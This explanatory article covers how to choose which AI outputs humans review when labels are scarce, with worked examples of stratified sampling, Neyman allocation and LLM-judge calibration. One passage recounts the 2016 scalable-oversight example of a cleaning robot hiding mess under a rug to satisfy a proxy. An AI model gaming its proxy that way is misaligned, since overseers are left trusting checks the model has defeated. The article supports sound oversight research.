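# Choosing which AI outputs humans should review when labels are scarce

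## Why human review has to be rationed

Selective human review means choosing a small part of an AI system's output for a person to judge. It is needed because a language model can write code, answer customers or operate a computer around the clock, while the people who could tell whether it did so well read no faster than before. Statisticians have studied how to make such choices for about a century, in survey sampling and the design of experiments, and machine learning researchers have added a branch called active learning.

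In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 software developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI tools. The volume of code changes submitted for review grew 3.1-fold over its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The company also put no limit on spending for AI tools, so its numbers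 are probably near the high end. He and colleagues consider how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output an open question.

Practitioners disagree about how much humans should review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants humans accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The statistical methods apply when humans review some outputs but not all.

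### Labels and what they cost

A label is a human judgement of one unit of model output, such as a pass or a fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. People collect labels to find out how often a system fails or to train a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes one such training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first judge a model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an output, and train the original model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. The target quantity is whatever the labels are meant to establish, such as the share of failures.

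Most of the effort in human review goes into reading. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is a test for automatic judges, built from recordings of people doing office and design work on a computer, with a median length of 121 steps. Contractors spent 212.5 hours on 850 of the test items, or 15 minutes each, even though they only had to confirm that a recording did not satisfy an instruction written for a different recording. More careful work takes longer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) required roughly 800 human hours for 1,019 labelled recordings of AI agents.

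Hurrying the reviewers does not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues count the trade-off between cost and quality among the fundamental limits of human feedback. For example, including long conversations makes the feedback less efficient to collect or lowers its quality. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention among the reasons why human judgements could introduce systematic error into training. So the budget, meaning the number of labels or hours of reviewer time available, is best treated as fixed, and the remaining question is which outputs to spend it on.

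### What an LLM judge offers

An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, is attractive because it is cheap. The two strongest judges that Sun and colleagues tested cost about $45 and $100 to score all 1,019 recordings, or at most ten cents per recording. For simple material, LLM labels may even be better value than human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares the two as training data for software that detects hate speech on TikTok. Three of the four language models in the study performed best when trained on a large set of LLM labels, which cost roughly a tenth as much as the full human set.

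The judges make many mistakes, though, when they assess a hundred steps of computer work instead of a short comment. The best judge in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of recordings. On a subset of 284 hard recordings, it agreed on 69.7%, about what a judge would score by answering "fail" every time. Across all the judges, accepting a bad recording was three times as common as rejecting a good one.

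Judges don't always err toward approval, so discounting their approvals is not enough to correct their bias. On the harder part of *AgentHorizon*, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record, rejected 90.0% of the bad recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the good ones. Lù and colleagues found that other judges were too lenient. The size and direction of a judge's bias on a new task are therefore unknown until people have labelled some of the same outputs. It makes sense to have the judge review every output and humans review a few. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human labels to correct the bias in a model's predictions, is one formal version of this approach.

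### Steps, runs and trees of subtasks

When a model only answers questions, a reviewer checks one answer at a time. An agent, a model that acts on its own through a computer, leaves a longer record called a run, which researchers often call a "trajectory". A run starts with an instruction and continues through a series of steps to the final result. Each step includes what was on the screen, the agent's reasoning, and its action, such as a click.

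The level of a review is the size of the unit being judged, which can be a step, a group of steps, a run or a whole system. A verdict at one level does not translate directly into a verdict at another. In one 115-step recording in *AgentHorizon*, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle in it, but one step added a pentagon instead. Later steps recoloured and exported the design as requested, so the result looks finished. A reviewer who labels the whole recording will write "fail", which does not show which step caused the failure. If reviewers label single steps instead, they will find nearly all of them correct and may never see the one that added the pentagon.

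Smaller units are not always easier to judge either. *CUARewardBench* (2025), another test for judges of computer-using agents, has human labels for both whole runs and single steps. The paper reports that redundant actions were much less harmful than wrong ones and considerably harder to identify reliably, and it leaves most of them out.

Some agents delegate parts of their work to other agents. An agent writing a market report might give the figures to one sub-agent and the text to another, and the sub-agent working on the figures might give the charts to a third. The record of the work then forms a tree, with the whole task at the root, subtasks on the branches and single actions at the leaves. People can review the work at any level, from a few items near the root that each take a long time to check to a great many small ones near the leaves.

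### Where the question arose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its name in AI safety, scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's owner wants something like the approval of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can supply that for every training example. The robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, which it can achieve by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining rare true evaluations with frequent readings of an imperfect proxy. Today, human labels are the true evaluations and an LLM judge is the proxy.

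The term has since widened. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* applies it to tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Selecting outputs better helps with cost and time, but it does little where the reviewer lacks expertise, because it doesn't make the outputs easier to understand.

The 2016 paper also contains the main distinction between kinds of design. In its random setting, which is a design fixed in advance, the learning system sees its true reward on a random subset of occasions. One proposed experiment was to reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes and see whether the system still learned nearly as quickly. In its active setting, the system requests the reward wherever it would be most useful for learning. This is an adaptive design, in which earlier labels influence which outputs people review next. Active learning uses such a design to train a model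 with fewer labels.

A review plan is fixed if its review rates are set before the first label comes in, even if the rates differ between outputs. For example, a fixed plan could send humans one in fifty of the outputs a judge approved and one in five of those it flagged as doubtful. The plan becomes adaptive when the labels start to change the rates. A fixed design is simpler to analyse because every output's review probability (the chance that it goes to a human) is known from the start. An adaptive design can react to surprises, but what gets reviewed then depends on what reviewers found earlier.

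Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the question of levels in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Direction 16 concerns hierarchies of AI systems that report to one another and to people, like departments in a company. In Direction 17, lower systems send queries upwards when they lack the information to act safely. People could answer these queries only at the top level, or at most or all levels. Critch and Krueger called active learning "potentially necessary" for an AI system to use the human labour in its training efficiently.

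They leaned towards having people at most levels because this keeps more people in work and preserves valuable skills, and because existing law already has ways to hold individuals responsible inside a hierarchy. They compared it with financial audits, where California's tax authority could never audit every company itself, so independent accountants do part of the work at an intermediate level. Direction 17 doesn't estimate how much a human answer at one level reveals about the levels above and below it, or how useful an hour of review is at each level. Without such estimates, a fixed number of hours cannot be divided sensibly between the levels.

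### Ten thousand runs and four hundred reviews

Suppose an agent has made 10,000 runs of 20 steps each, and an LLM judge has marked 9,000 of them "fine" and 1,000 "doubtful". In fact, 90 of the fine runs (1%) and 500 of the doubtful ones (50%) failed, so 590 runs failed in total, or 5.9%. The company that operates the agent knows the judge's marks but not the failure rates. It wants to estimate the overall rate, but it can review only 400 whole runs, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each.

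The company could skip the reviews and count every doubtful run as a failure. That gives a failure rate of 10%, which is 4.1 percentage points too high. This error is a bias, meaning it would persist even if the same judge read another 10,000 runs.

The simplest unbiased alternative is to have people review 400 runs drawn at random and use their failure rate as the estimate. Every run then has a 4% chance of being reviewed. Over many draws, the estimate would average the true failure rate of 5.9%, but the company draws only once. A draw of 400 runs contains 23.6 failures on average, and a particular draw could easily contain 19 or 28, which would give an estimate of 4.75% or 7%.

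Variance measures this scatter. It is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Write 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that passes, so that the mean is 0.059. A failing run lies 0.941 from the mean and a passing run 0.059, and the average of the squared distances works out at

0.059 × 0.941 ≈ 0.0555.

That is the variance of a single label. When one averages independent labels, the variance of the average is the variance of one label divided by their number, here 0.0555 / 400 ≈ 0.000139. The square root returns the figure to the original units:

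standard error = √(0.059 × 0.941 / 400) ≈ 0.0118, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. About 95 samples in 100 give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, in this case between roughly 3.5% and 8.3%. This is precise enough to establish that fewer than one run in ten fails, but not to tell whether last week's update lowered the rate from 7% to 6%.

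Halving the standard error with random reviews takes four times as many labels (1,600 reviews, or 400 hours), because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. The alternative is to allocate the same 400 reviews differently. Random sampling doesn't use the judge's marks, so about 360 of the reviews go to runs marked "fine" and turn up three or four failures, while the remaining 40 or so go to the doubtful runs and turn up about 20.

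## What the labels are for: measuring, comparing, training or finding failures

Whether the company should spend about 360 of its 400 random reviews on runs marked "fine" depends on what it wants the labels for. People label outputs for four main purposes: to estimate a rate, such as the share of runs that fail; to pick the best of several models; to train a model; or to find rare failures so that someone can fix them. The company has to choose one of these purposes before it can decide which outputs are most worth reviewing.

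Suppose the company tests a replacement model on the same tasks, and on one task both models produce the same spreadsheet. A label on that spreadsheet doesn't help rank the models, because they either both pass or both fail. It still helps estimate a failure rate, since it counts as one observation for each model. It is useful for training if the model being trained could not have predicted it. For someone looking for failures, the spreadsheet is worth reviewing only if there is a fair chance that it is wrong.

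### Comparing two models where their results differ

Suppose the two models produce the same output on 8,000 of the 10,000 tasks. Of the other 2,000, only the current model fails 250, only the replacement fails 150, and both pass or both fail the remaining 1,600. The replacement's failure rate is therefore lower by (250 − 150) / 10,000, or one percentage point.

To estimate this gap, the company can score a task 1 if only the current model fails, −1 if only the replacement fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. Over all 10,000 tasks, the variance of the score is 0.04 − 0.01² = 0.0399. A shared result takes one review and two different results take two, so a random task costs 1.2 reviews on average, and 400 reviews cover about 333 tasks:

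standard error = √(0.0399 / 333) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

That is larger than the gap itself. If the company draws only from the 2,000 tasks where the results differ, 400 reviews cover 200 tasks. The average score among them is 0.05 and the variance is 0.2 − 0.05² = 0.1975. Since these tasks make up a fifth of the total, the error in the overall gap is also scaled down to a fifth:

standard error = 0.2 × √(0.1975 / 200) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.6 percentage points.

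Random sampling would need about three times as many reviews to do as well. But the company would not know how often either model fails, because nobody has reviewed the 8,000 shared results.

### Expected information gain

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to any number of models. Its method, SELECT-LLM, starts with every model's answer to every question. Each label is a reference answer to one question, which can be used to score all the models at once. The method picks the next question to label by expected information gain, which is the average amount the label would reduce uncertainty about which model is best.

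SELECT-LLM starts by giving each of the m models a probability of 1/m of being the best. When a reference answer comes in, it multiplies each model's probability by exp(s/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here s is the similarity between the model's answer and the reference, and τ controls how much a single label counts. Models whose answers are more similar to the references gain probability relative to the others.

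An exact calculation of the gain would have to go through every reference answer that someone might write, which is impossible for open-ended text. Durmazkeser and colleagues approximate it in two stages. They replace the logarithm in the formula with a quadratic, so that the gain depends on how differently each pair of models would score against the possible references. Then they substitute the dissimilarity between the two models' own answers, which requires no label at all. The next question to label is the one with the lowest value of

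Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ × Pₖ × s(answerⱼ, answerₖ),

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best. The sum is the average similarity between the answers of two models drawn at random according to those probabilities.

For example, suppose models A and B each have a 0.45 probability of being the best and model C has a 0.10 probability, and let similarity be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. On the first question, A and B agree and C differs, which gives a sum of 0.82. On the second, A and C agree and B differs, which gives about 0.51. The method picks the second question because it separates A from B, while the first only separates them from C, which is unlikely to be the best. If all three models give the same answer, the sum reaches its maximum of 1 and the method ranks the question last.

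Durmazkeser and colleagues checked the approximation in a simulation small enough that they could compute the exact gain. In at least 99.9% of trials, the rule's first choice was among the top 5% of questions by exact gain. They note that this does not prove the same holds for open-ended text.

### How many labels these methods saved

The main experiments covered 156 models and 23 combinations of dataset, set-up and scoring method, with tasks ranging from school mathematics to translation. The baselines were random selection and four older strategies that Durmazkeser and colleagues adapted to language models. The strongest baseline was usually "Min Agreement", which picks the questions where the models agree least but doesn't use the labels to work out which models could still be the best. To identify the best model in all 1,000 repeated samples, SELECT-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest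 baseline, with reductions ranging from 14.9% for Russian–English translation to 81.8% for news summaries.

These savings apply when the label budget is large enough to make the choice certain. With few labels, SELECT-LLM's advantage is less clear. Min Agreement was ahead early on in six of the 23 settings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the budget where SELECT-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, it chose a model that scored at least 14.4% below the best in one sample in twenty. The corresponding shortfall for random selection was 2.4%. SELECT-LLM did have the smallest such shortfall in 64 of 92 comparisons, but a company that can label only a handful of outputs cannot count on the same savings.

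The labels in these experiments were reference answers that came with the benchmarks, and no person labelled anything new. Software compared the models' answers with the reference answers. The study leaves out human preferences and other noisy or biased sources of labels.

The same group's earlier method, LLM Selector, uses preferences instead of reference answers. In *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) compare each candidate's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and record a win, a draw or a loss. Before collecting a label, they estimate what it would reveal using ten crude judges, which favour answers worded like the other models' answers. They then pick the question that, by this estimate, would leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

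The tests compared LLM Selector with alternatives including random selection and four other rules, using six benchmarks and 151 models. LLM Selector needed 58.33% fewer labelled questions than the best alternative on Arena-Hard (general dialogue), 50.40% fewer on MediQA (medical questions) and 40.00% fewer on MT-Bench (longer dialogues). On the other three benchmarks, it needed about as many as the best alternative. Matching the best alternative is still useful, because the best alternative differed between benchmarks and a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

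LLM judges supplied all the labels, GPT-4 for text and Prometheus-Vision for images. The experiments therefore show how quickly the method finds the model that the judge would rank first after labelling every example. People might rank a different model first. Labelling one question on Arena-Hard, which had 68 candidate models, requires nearly 70 comparisons with the baseline. GPT-4 can make those cheaply, but a person would need hours.

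One way to avoid so many comparisons is to stop testing models that are clearly behind. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) choose one model-question pair at a time. Their simpler algorithm gives each model an optimistic score, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the model answers more questions. It then tests the model with the highest optimistic score. This leaves fewer outputs to generate as well as fewer to score. They found the best model or prompt with 5–15% of the usual evaluations, using GPT-4 Turbo or simple answer matching to score the outputs.

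How much this saves depends on how far apart the candidates are. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by adding up 1/gap² for every losing candidate, where the gap is how far it falls behind the best one. A candidate ten percentage points behind adds 100 to the total, and one that is a single point behind adds 10,000. The total was 966 for 154 models on the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval, but 107,445 for 205 prompts given to one model on GSM8K. A company that has already narrowed its choice to two close candidates has no weak ones left to drop, so it can expect smaller savings.

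### A label budget for pairwise comparisons

Public leaderboards need a score for every model, with a margin of error, and not just the name of the winner. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive how often to send each pair of answers to a human so that the total variance of the scores is as small as possible. When reviewers can only name a winner, their rule reduces to

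review probability = influence × √(p(1 − p)) / √(λ × cost).

Here p is the probability that a reviewer prefers the first answer, and influence is how strongly a change in p affects the models' scores. The constant λ makes the expected cost match the budget. Each pair's review probability has a lower limit above zero and an upper limit of 1.

The term √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the label. It is 0.5 when reviewers are evenly split and 0.3 when nine in ten prefer the same answer. Other things being equal, the evenly split pair therefore gets five thirds as many reviews as the other, and a pair that costs four times as much to review gets half as many. If reviewers can declare a tie, they will always do so for two identical answers, so the label has no variance and the pair gets only the minimum number of reviews. The rule has the same form as Neyman allocation, which the next section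 explains.

The company has to estimate p before it has the labels, using either old data or an LLM judge. In a simulation on synthetic data with a budget of 2,000 labels, the rule lowered the squared error of the scores by about 4%, 8% and 15% compared with random labelling, depending on how the scores were defined. Frauen and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the gain is small, and it is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap in all three cases.

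### Average error and worst-case error

A leaderboard can be accurate even if the estimates for single outputs are far off, because the errors partly cancel. But a company that acts on individual scores, for example by refunding customers whose task went badly, cares more about keeping the largest error small.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work out how to divide a fixed number of readings among answers when a judge's score for the same answer varies from one reading to the next. If an answer's scores have standard deviation σ, the average of n scores has a typical error of σ/√n. The largest error is as small as possible when all the errors are equal, so each answer should get readings in proportion to σ². For the most accurate overall average, the readings should be in proportion to σ instead. The table compares the two rules for 100 readings split between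 two answers with standard deviations of 1 and 3.

| Readings of each answer | Error, steady answer | Error, variable answer | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (equal) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 25 and 75 (best for the average) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 90 (best for the worst case) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The allocation that is best for the worst case is no better than an equal split for the average.

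Nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand. Saha and colleagues therefore start by reading every answer equally often, estimate how much each answer's scores vary, and then keep choosing the answer with the largest estimated error for the next reading. They tested this method on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, but the scores in the test came from two small language models. With the same number of readings, the largest error was lower than with an equal split in all eight settings. They also claim that the method needs about half as many readings as an equal split, but 50,000 adaptive readings matched or beat 100,000 equally split ones in only four of the eight settings.

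More readings only remove the random part of a judge's error, not its bias.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a random sample may contain none at all. If a share p of all outputs fail, the chance that n random reviews find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

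highest compatible rate ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers find no failures in n randomly chosen runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 400 random reviews without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of runs fail. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, it would need 30,000 reviews without a failure, or 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

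Random sampling is a poor way to find failures for engineers to fix. In the example of the 10,000 runs, the company finds about 24 failures by reviewing 400 runs at random. If it instead reviews 400 of the runs that the judge marked "doubtful", half of which failed, it finds about 200.

The company cannot use this search to estimate how often its agent fails, though. The 50% failure rate among the reviewed runs describes only runs that the judge already suspected, and the true overall rate is 5.9%. Dividing the 200 failures by all 10,000 runs gives 2%, which is only a lower limit because it counts every unreviewed run as a success. The search would have found the same 200 failures if the "fine" runs had contained 9 or 900 failures instead of 90. The rule of three also does not apply when a search like this finds no failures, because 400 clean reviews of doubtful runs would provide no information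 about the runs that the judge had wrongly approved.

The company can split its review budget between measuring the failure rate and finding failures. If it reviews 300 random runs instead of 400, the standard error of the failure rate rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Using the other 100 reviews on doubtful runs uncovers about 50 failures, raising the total from 24 to roughly 68.

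## Giving more labels to the outputs that are hardest to predict

A company that only wants to know its agent's failure rate can estimate it more accurately by giving the runs its judge marked "doubtful" more of the 400 reviews than a random draw would. Runs marked "fine" almost always pass, so a few reviews are enough to show that failures in that group are rare. A "doubtful" run passes about as often as it fails, so it takes many reviews to estimate that group's failure rate accurately.

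The company can therefore sample from the two groups separately. Survey statisticians call such groups strata. It works out a failure rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all runs:

estimate = 0.9 × failure rate of reviewed fine runs + 0.1 × failure rate of reviewed doubtful runs.

The weights stay the same however the company splits its reviews, so reviewing doubtful runs more often changes the variance of the estimate without biasing it.

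### Neyman allocation

Let W be a group's share of all runs, σ the standard deviation of its labels and n the number of reviews it gets. The variance of the estimate is then

W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂.

One more review in a group lowers that group's term by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger in one group than in the other, the company can lower the total by moving a review there from the other group. The split is best when the reductions are equal, which happens when Wσ/n is the same in both groups. Each group should therefore get labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

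For pass/fail labels, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. That is about 0.0995 for the fine runs and 0.5 for the doubtful ones. Multiplying by size gives

fine: 9,000 × 0.0995 ≈ 896
doubtful: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500.

Dividing 400 reviews in the ratio 896 to 500 sends 257 to fine runs and 143 to doubtful ones, so

standard error = √(0.9² × 0.0099 / 257 + 0.1² × 0.25 / 143) ≈ 0.0070, or 0.7 percentage points.

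With random sampling, the company would need about 1,140 reviews to be as precise, which would take 285 hours instead of 100. The table compares this split with some others.

| Fine and doubtful runs reviewed | Standard error (points) | Random reviews needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Left to chance | 1.18 | 400 |
| 360 and 40 (proportional to size) | 0.92 | 650 |
| 257 and 143 (Neyman) | 0.70 | 1,140 |
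| 200 and 200 (equal) | 0.73 | 1,060 |
| 61 and 339 | 1.18 | 400 |

The proportional split gives about the same mix of runs as a random draw, but it fixes the mix in advance, and that alone reduces the error to 0.92 points. The equal split does well here only because there are two groups and the best split happens to be fairly even.

Under Neyman allocation, 64% of the reviews still go to runs that the judge rated fine. A doubtful run is five times as likely to be reviewed as a fine one (14% against 3%), but there are nine times as many fine runs. Even a low failure rate among those 9,000 runs adds substantial uncertainty to the estimated total.

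The company has to guess the failure rates before using the rule, but the guess can be rough. If the company thought that 0.1% of fine runs fail, when the true figure is 1%, it would review 145 fine runs and 255 doubtful ones, and the standard error would rise only to 0.8 points. If it guessed 0.01%, it would end up with the split in the last row of the table, which is no better than random sampling.

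### From groups to single outputs

Many judges can output a probability of failure instead of a mark. The company can then treat each run as its own group and set a separate review probability for it. By the same argument as before, the review probability should be proportional to the standard deviation of the label, given the judge's output for that run.

The standard deviation is 0.5 for a run with a 50% chance of failing and 0.1 for one with a 1% chance. A run that the judge rates 99% likely to have failed also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it gets few reviews, even though someone looking for failures to fix would start with it.

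*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extends the rule to scores and other kinds of label. It makes the probability of reviewing an output proportional to the model's estimate of how far its prediction is from the human label. The overall estimate uses the model's predictions for all outputs and corrects them with the human labels, as the next section explains.

Small differences in the formula can greatly change how reviews are divided. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lists two uncertainty scores for yes/no labels, √(p(1 − p)) and 2 × min(p, 1 − p), and uses the latter in its experiments. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the square-root score drops to a fifth of its value and the other to a fiftieth. In the running example, 2 × min(p, 1 − p) would send only 61 reviews to the fine runs and 339 to the doubtful ones, the same split as in the last row of the table.

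*Pro-Active Inference* protects against this by mixing in some uniform sampling, so that every output keeps a reasonable chance of review. If the company picked half its reviews by this score and half at random, it would review about 210 fine runs and 190 doubtful ones. The standard error would be 0.72 points, nearly as low as with Neyman allocation. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) chooses how much uniform sampling to mix in by estimating how good the uncertainty scores are.

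### Estimating how uncertain a label is

A model fitted to the labels collected so far can help predict which of the remaining labels are uncertain. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for image classifiers and other conventional machine learning models. The aim is to estimate a model's average loss from as few labelled test examples as possible, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the loss on each unlabelled example. The method draws the next example with probability proportional to the predicted loss, and ideally retrains the surrogate after every new label.

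Their rule uses the expected loss rather than the standard deviation because the estimate doesn't fill in predictions for unlabelled examples. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and the method draws them in proportion to their losses, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Dividing either loss by its probability gives their total, 4, so a single label is enough to find it. In practice nobody knows the losses in advance, so the precision depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. An example that the model is certain to get wrong would be among the most likely to get a label under this rule, but would get none under a rule based on the standard deviation.

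Kossen and colleagues also explain why active learning methods don't carry over directly to testing. Active learning usually avoids examples with inherently noisy labels because the model learns little from them. But these examples can contribute a lot to the average loss, so a test has to include them.

The simplest way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label texts and then state the probability that each label was correct. As human labels came in, they fitted a model that predicts GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, and set each text's probability of human review in proportion to the square root of that prediction. They suggest refitting the model after every 50 or 100 labels.

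They tested the method on five quantities, such as the share of left-leaning news articles and the effect of hedging on how polite a request sounds. The texts came from public datasets that already had human labels. The method needed between about 250 and 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. With 500 human labels, it was as precise as using 30% to 319% more human labels alone.

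Not all of this gain comes from choosing the right texts to label. The comparison method, which picked texts at random, always gave GPT-4o's labels full weight, while the confidence-driven method could give them less weight when they were poor. On two of the five quantities, the comparison method did worse than human labels alone, which suggests the weighting mattered. For the share of right-leaning articles, where GPT-4o's labels helped both methods, the gains were almost the same (64% and 61%). Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen review probabilities can lead to a larger error than uniform sampling.

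A third source is disagreement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a smaller model answer every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest fall into four groups according to how varied the answers are. Within each group, the average share of answers that match the most common one stands in for p. The number of labels per group is then proportional to

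group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).

Since the square root is never larger than 0.5, the sum in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25. This means no group's labelling rate can be much more than five thirds of another's, which keeps the design close to proportional. On four benchmarks, with models that included the GPT-5.4 series, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision. With 70 labels, it reduced the squared error by up to 28%. Software can check the answers in all four benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to work that people have to judge.

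The paper also tested two adaptations of the 2021 method for models that write out their answers, and neither beat random sampling. When the smaller model makes a hard question look easy, that question gets a very low review probability, and if it is selected anyway, its label has an outsized effect on the estimate. Grouping limits this effect because all the questions in a group have the same review probability.

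### How much unequal rates can save

Grouping outputs by the judge's score and sampling each group in proportion to its size already captures part of the benefit, and it requires no guess about the standard deviations. Putting both splits into the variance formula shows how much Neyman allocation can add:

labels needed with a proportional split / labels needed with Neyman allocation = average of σ² / (average of σ)²,

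where both averages run over all outputs. If every group has the same σ, the ratio is 1 and there is nothing to gain. In the running example, the average of σ² is 0.0339 and the average of σ is 0.1395, so the ratio is 1.74 and Neyman allocation needs 43% fewer labels. The saving is large because one group's standard deviation is five times the other's.

Real groups often differ less. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates the share of questions that GPT-5.5 answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, after grouping the answers by the model's confidence. The true share is 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points for a proportional split and 2.41 for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Neyman allocation could therefore match the proportional split with about 4% fewer labels. Giving each group the same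 number of labels led to an error of 4.56 points, compared with the 2.8 expected from random sampling, because most answers fell into a few of the groups and the equal split gave too many labels to the others.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compares separate review rates with a single rate for two groups of outputs. The judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group but only 10% in the other. Even with this large difference in the judge's quality, separate rates reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9%.

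*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful comparison so far. It uses three datasets of human preferences, along with answers from 19 question-answering systems that people had checked for whether the cited evidence supported them. All the automatic scores were available to every method, but each human label a method used counted toward its total, including labels used to estimate the standard deviations. The reference method sorted the outputs into ten groups by score, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels.

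The researchers adapted robust sampling, which mixes uniform and uncertainty-based sampling, to their data. It had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat this simple reference method for only four. Reported gains over uniform sampling may therefore come largely from using the judge's scores at all, which a proportional split also does.

Unequal rates helped more in some datasets. In others, they increased the error because human labels varied a lot among outputs that the judge had scored confidently. Learning the rates from a first batch of labels worked best when the researchers pulled them towards rates based on the scores alone. Compared with using only the scores, this lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in just one of eight set-ups with preference data. The researchers recommend starting with the proportional design and adding to it only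 if there is evidence that the addition helps.

### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive rater

So far the judge's work has counted as free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to spend one budget on both a cheap rater and an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every output that enters the evaluation, and the expensive rater scores some of them. If every output has the same chance of getting the expensive rating, the best review rate is

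√(cost ratio × E / (V − E)).

The cost ratio is the price of a cheap rating divided by the price of an expensive one. V is the variance of the expensive ratings, and E is the cheap rater's average squared error in predicting them. If E is close to V or larger, the cheap rater isn't worth using.

The judge in the running example fails this test if the company treats "fine" as a failure probability of 0 and "doubtful" as 1. Those predictions are wrong for the 90 runs marked "fine" that failed and the 500 marked "doubtful" that passed, so E is 0.059, which is higher than V, at 0.0555. If the company instead uses failure probabilities of 1% for "fine" and 50% for "doubtful", E falls to 0.0339 and the judge becomes useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate their cheap raters in a similar way, using either related data or the first 200 expensive labels.

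If a human review costs $10 and a judge's reading costs ten cents, the formula gives a human review rate of about one run in eight. If the rate can differ between outputs, each output's rate should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. For the company, that means reviewing about one in 15 fine runs and one in three doubtful ones.

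With $5,000, human reviews alone would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Adding the judge with a single review rate lowers it to 0.9, and separate rates lower it to 0.7. This last figure is no better than the Neyman split of 257 and 143 achieves, which also costs $5,000 if the judge reads all 10,000 runs. When the judge is this cheap, the exact number of runs it reads makes little difference. The formula is more useful when the judge is expensive, for example because it uses tools or reasons at length.

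In the main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For a typical error of five percentage points, the method with separate rates required about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. Both raters were AI models, not people. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten readings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts.

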